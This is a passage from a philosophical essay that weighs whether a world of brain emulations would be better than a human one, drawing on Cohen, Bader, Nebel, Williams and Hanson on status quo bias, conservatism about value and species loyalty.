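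A fairer version would let the ems live as long as they liked but forbid new copies, so their numbers fell slowly. Hughes might accept that. Hanson would see it as a loss, because many ems with lives worth living would never exist, but he already thinks there is a reason to create them. The test therefore gives neither of them much reason to change their view. It gives a reason only to someone who would regret the missing copies in a world with ems but not in ours.

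We can also imagine ten trillion ems debating whether to shrink, over many generations, to ten billion biological humans. With the numbers from the earlier example of total utilitarianism, average wellbeing would rise eightyfold while the total would fall by more than nine-tenths. The ems would probably refuse. Some might do so because they care about the total, and others because they were used to being ems, just as the Californians with unreliable electricity were used to it. Neither their refusal nor ours would prove which world is better.

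Asking someone who did not know which world already existed would be more informative. The researchers in the investment experiment measured the bias this way, by comparing people's choices with those of others who had no starting point. Someone who did not know would have to choose between a huge population of poor ems and a much smaller one of happy humans on their merits. Without status quo bias, she would still face the disagreement about total wellbeing that divided Hanson and Hughes.

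### Whether existing things deserve extra weight

The argument so far depends on the assumption that a world is not better just because it is the one we have. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen partly disagreed. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defended a "bias in favour of retaining what is of value" even when something of greater value could replace it. If he is right, people can prefer the present world to a somewhat better em world without making a mistake.

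Cohen thinks that valuable things matter as the particular things they are. He calls this particular value and distinguishes it from personal value, which something has because of its relation to us, as a wedding dress does for the woman who wore it. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate particular value with a family that has an old, arthritic dog called Jessie. A friend offers them a puppy that would be cuter, friendlier and better at playing with the children. If they put Jessie down to make room for the puppy, they treat her as a container for the pleasure she provides.

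Cohen applied both ideas to human beings. He imagined a man steadily replacing his own flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and called it a "ghastly scenario". He did not want to remove even envy from human nature, because our faults are part of what makes us the creatures we cherish. He thought we have reason to preserve humans because they are valuable, and a further reason because "they are us".

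This defends biological humans much better than the claim that flesh is special, since Cohen would have wanted to preserve silicon if evolution had made us out of it. But he also thought that a large enough gain can outweigh the bias, and that justice always does. His view therefore gives people a reason not to replace humanity with ems, but leaves open how strong that reason is. It gives them hardly any reason not to add ems to a world where humans continue to live well, because nothing valuable has to disappear.

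Pugh and colleagues also point out that future humans do not exist yet. Cohen's argument clearly applies to Jane, who is alive today, but it is less clear that it gives a reason not to let ems take the place of her future great-grandchildren, unless humanity itself is an existing thing that can be preserved. The argument might even support uploading Jane. Pugh and colleagues think that life-extending drugs would conserve something valuable, and uploading Jane would do the same if she were dying and could survive as an upload.

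They add that conservatives need not oppose all change. All Souls, Cohen's college at Oxford, has acquired plumbing and electricity over the centuries without ceasing to be All Souls. A conservative could accept those changes and still object to a glass tower in the middle of its main quadrangle. Gradual uploading by volunteers over several generations might be like the plumbing, but Hanson's forecast, in which ems take over nearly all work within a year or two, is much more like the tower.

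### A bonus for whatever exists

The philosopher Ralf Bader (2013) raises a deeper difficulty in a review of Cohen's book *Finding Oneself in the Other*. He points out that if existing things have some extra value on top of their other value, a replacement will have that extra value too as soon as it exists.

Suppose human society has a value of 100, plus another 30 because it exists, and an em society would have a value of 120. Beforehand, a conservative compares 130 with 120 and opposes the change. Afterward, the em society has its own 30 for existing, so she compares 150 with 130 and should be glad the change happened. She would be right to fight against the em world and right to defend it a year later. This would explain why both the humans and the ems in the earlier example refuse to change places, but it gives each society a bonus for existing without settling whether either deserves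 one.

Bader also notes that Cohen thought things that are going to exist can deserve the same respect as things that already exist. So if a new thing will replace an old one whatever we do, a conservative should be equally biased in favor of both, because both belong to the world we are bound to have. Hanson thinks nobody gets to choose whether ems arrive. If he is right, Cohen's followers would have as much reason to cherish the coming ems as the humans who preceded them. Their conservatism would count against ems only if people could prevent them.

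Bader suggests that we instead think of existing things as having a status that others must respect. Applied to humans, this would mean that nobody may destroy or dispossess them to make room for something better. It would not make a world with humans more valuable than a world of ems, so someone could accept Bader's view and still agree with Hanson that a future with ems would be better, as long as nobody brought it about by sacrificing the people who are here now.

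In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), the philosopher Jacob Nebel accepts that Cohen's view is a form of status quo bias, but argues that such a bias can be "fully rational". His argument depends on separating two kinds of case. In the first, a genie offers the British Parliament a switch to driving on the right, with new road signs and new habits, at no cost. Nothing valuable would be lost, and many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left just because Britain drives on it now. In the second, which comes from the Bible, Job loses his children and God later gives him ten more. Even if the new children are just as good, Job has every reason to wish he still had the first ones, because he has lost particular people.

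Nebel thinks this gives people who fail the reversal test a partial defense. Those who want human intelligence neither to rise nor to fall can say that either change would damage existing ways of life that are worth preserving. The defense is only partial because the benefits of a change may still outweigh the damage. Nebel also warns that people are likely to give this reason too much weight or use it as an excuse. He thinks preventing injustice and harm usually matters more than preserving good things. So a critic of ems can't use his argument to defend all of the present world, since much of it is neither good nor just.

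The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that we already know people have an irrational attachment to the status quo, and that conservatism about value turns this attachment into a theory. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the theory's appeal. But Job's grief does not look like an error in reasoning, and anyone who calls it one needs an argument that does not assume that only total value matters. Even those who share the conservative intuition disagree about what justifies it. Nebel's later paper *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021) distinguishes three explanations of why we should preserve valuable things, finds problems with two of them, and defends the third, object-affecting conservatism.

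### Loyalty to one's own kind

In *The Human Prejudice*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams offers a different defense of favoring humans, one that does not require humans to be especially valuable. He argues that there is no cosmic point of view from which to judge who matters, so people who favor humans need not claim that humans are more important than anything else. They need only mean that humans are "more important to us", which is unsurprising because we are human.

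Critics compare this preference for human beings with racism. Williams replies that racists, when challenged, had to invent further reasons, such as the supposed stupidity of the people they mistreated, and those reasons were false. But when we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without needing a further reason. He thinks we do this out of loyalty to our species, which we seldom notice because no other species on Earth can argue with us about it.

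Williams imagines that kind, reasonable and good-looking aliens arrive. They have long experience of running peaceful societies and have learned that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they will painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate on principle, and others would resist under a banner like "Defend humanity". Williams then supposes that the aliens study our history and decide that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Someone who has promised to ignore every human prejudice might have to agree with them. At that point, he says, the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

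A person who feels this way about ems can reject Hanson's future without showing that it would contain less wellbeing. But it is unclear which side ems would be on. Williams uses "human being" to mean an animal of our species, which excludes them. Yet an em, unlike the aliens, would remember a human childhood, love particular people and speak a human language, and Hanson expects it to keep most human habits of mind. If our loyalty is to people who share our way of life, the early ems have a strong claim to it. A later mind of the kind Alexander predicts, with nothing left but its current task, would have a much weaker claim.

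Ems could also ask why they should be copied, taxed or switched off, and humans would owe them an answer. Williams thought that with animals, the only question is how we should treat them, because they cannot ask us for a justification. He said that anyone who took the same attitude to intelligent aliens would have seriously underestimated the problem.

The main problem with Williams's defense is that loyalty is sometimes a vice. The college teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")* ask which group loyalties are acceptable, and why loyalty to our species should need no justification when loyalty to a race does. They also express doubt that anyone who questions human privilege must adopt the point of view of the universe. A human can decide, from an ordinary human point of view, that suffering matters wherever it occurs. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*,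 defends Williams against similar objections from Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu, including the objection that species membership is arbitrary.

Ems could also make their own version of the argument. If humans may side with humans because they are human, ems may side with ems, and Williams gives neither a reason to think the other is mistaken. His argument could justify humans in defending themselves, and perhaps in refusing to build ems at all, but it could not show that a world of ems would be bad, and it would not help anyone persuade the ems.

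Williams also attacks the impartial standpoint that utilitarians recommend. He says that anyone who felt all the suffering in the world as if it were his own, even for a few seconds, would want to annihilate the planet. This argument works best against people who care only about reducing suffering. Hanson counts lives worth living as a gain, so someone with his values who took this standpoint would also feel everyone's contentment and might want there to be more of it.

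### Whether there is a status quo to defend

Hanson also argues, without appealing to anyone's bias, that human values have changed enormously and will keep changing, so people who want to protect our values from ems are trying to protect something that will not last anyway.

In the blog post *Forage vs Farm Future*, Hanson describes two earlier transitions, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Farming required people to do what he calls "quite unnatural things", and religion, honor, politeness and strong social pressure got them to do so. Industry then made people rich, and the pressure weakened. Hanson thinks rich societies have been drifting back to the ways of foragers, with less war and cruelty, more sexual freedom and more respect for nature. He expects this to continue for a while if we keep getting richer, and to make people feel happier and more relaxed.

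Hanson does not expect it to last if the future is competitive. Ems would be poor and would have to accept very strange ways of living, so he thinks the farmers' stoicism, self-sacrifice and self-control might suit them better. Religious ems might be more willing to let a newer version replace them, and he suggests "Onward Christian robots" as their motto. One reader doubted this, because religious people are not always calm about death and might worry about damnation. Hanson was predicting which values would spread among ems and did not claim they were the best.

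If he is right, the values that make an em world look bad to us may be recent. Someone who prizes leisure and self-expression may have learned to do so because her society is rich, and a medieval farmer might have thought her spoiled. This should make critics less confident that their reactions are the natural human ones. But they can accept that values will change and still reasonably prefer some changes to others. A mother who knows that her daughter's values will differ from her own may still have good reason to hope that the daughter does not become cruel.

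### How earlier generations would have seen us

*Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016), a review published by the Future of Life Institute but not necessarily endorsed by it, reports Hanson's reminder that people in the past would have been as horrified by our lives as we are by the lives of ems. The review compares his book with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Huxley intended his novel as a warning, but much of what he described is now ordinary, including mass consumerism, mood-improving drugs and freer attitudes to sex, and most people today would choose our way of life over that of the 1930s. The reviewer expects people to come to accept ems in the same way, but still asks whether this is a future we want.

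The comparison is a fair warning against trusting our first reaction. Many things that shocked our great-grandparents turned out to be harmless or good, and some of our horror at ems will probably look silly too. But the comparison is weak evidence that an em world would be good. People in the 1930s would have preferred their own way of life and we prefer ours, the same pattern the researchers found among the electricity customers. If we treat the 1930s preference as bias, we should be suspicious of our own too.

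Huxley's novel is also an awkward example because the state has conditioned its citizens since before birth to approve of their society. Readers do not take that approval as a recommendation. Ems might likewise approve of their world mainly because employers had copied the people who would.

A better test is to ask what reasons each generation could give the previous one for preferring its own world. If we told a farmer from 1700 that almost all our children survive, we seldom go hungry and a toothache is a minor problem, he would understand why we would not change places with him, even if our manners disgusted him. Ems could tell us that they never get ill and enjoy beautiful surroundings, and we would understand that too. If they told us that they no longer minded being deleted after an hour's work, we might reasonably ask whether they had learned something or whether selection had removed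 everyone who did mind.

The last two centuries also differ from the em transition because people became richer as their customs changed, whereas ems would earn close to subsistence. The shift from foraging to farming may be a closer match, since farming supported far more people and made them live in ways that felt unnatural. If we are glad it happened, that may be because it eventually led to us, not because it was good for the farmers.

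### Successors that can last

Hanson takes the argument about changing values to a darker conclusion in *Staying Like Foragers* (2026), where he argues that the drift back to forager ways is weakening our civilization. He asked three large language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West for each of four periods and to classify each change as a move toward forager or farmer ways. On average, 89% of the changes they could classify in the last century were toward forager ways, compared with between 59% and 65% in each of the two centuries before that and 37% from 1400 to 1726.

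This is suggestive but not strong evidence, because the same models chose the changes and judged them, and they may have learned from writers who already believed in such a trend. A better test would have historians choose the changes without knowing what the list was for, and other people classify them.

Hanson thinks that young people and intellectuals now change our deepest values quickly, with little regard for whether a society with the new values can survive. He thinks our civilization will probably fall and be replaced by much less forager-like ones, perhaps built by the descendants of today's Amish and Haredim, two strict religious communities. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, an interview in The Trajectory's series about what should come after humanity, Hanson similarly expects the present world order to collapse and something more adaptive to succeed it unless we change course.

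These successors could also be biological humans. The Amish, for example, might share fewer of a modern critic's values than an em copied from one of her colleagues would. A critic who wants the future to belong to people like herself therefore cannot ensure it by keeping ems out.

But Hanson's warning also shows why we should not treat survival as a measure of value. Bostrom and Ord make this point when they reject the idea that evolution must have given us the best level of intelligence. "Evolution doesn't care about human happiness," they write, noting that a capacity for plunder and cruelty may once have helped our ancestors reproduce. Adaptiveness matters to anyone with hopes for the distant future, because a culture that cannot last will not protect anything for long, but we cannot judge from adaptiveness alone which lasting cultures would be worth having.

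Hanson wants to save what he loves about his own culture from being outcompeted. He writes that the drift toward forager ways created the intellectual world he has "known and loved" all his life, where young people talk about big ideas and sometimes change policy. He proposes ways to keep much of it, such as using betting markets to predict the effects of policies and having governments commit to goals they could not achieve if civilization collapsed. If the succession of values were nothing to regret, he would have no reason to try. Critics who hope to save leisure, love or biological humanity from an em economy want something very similar.
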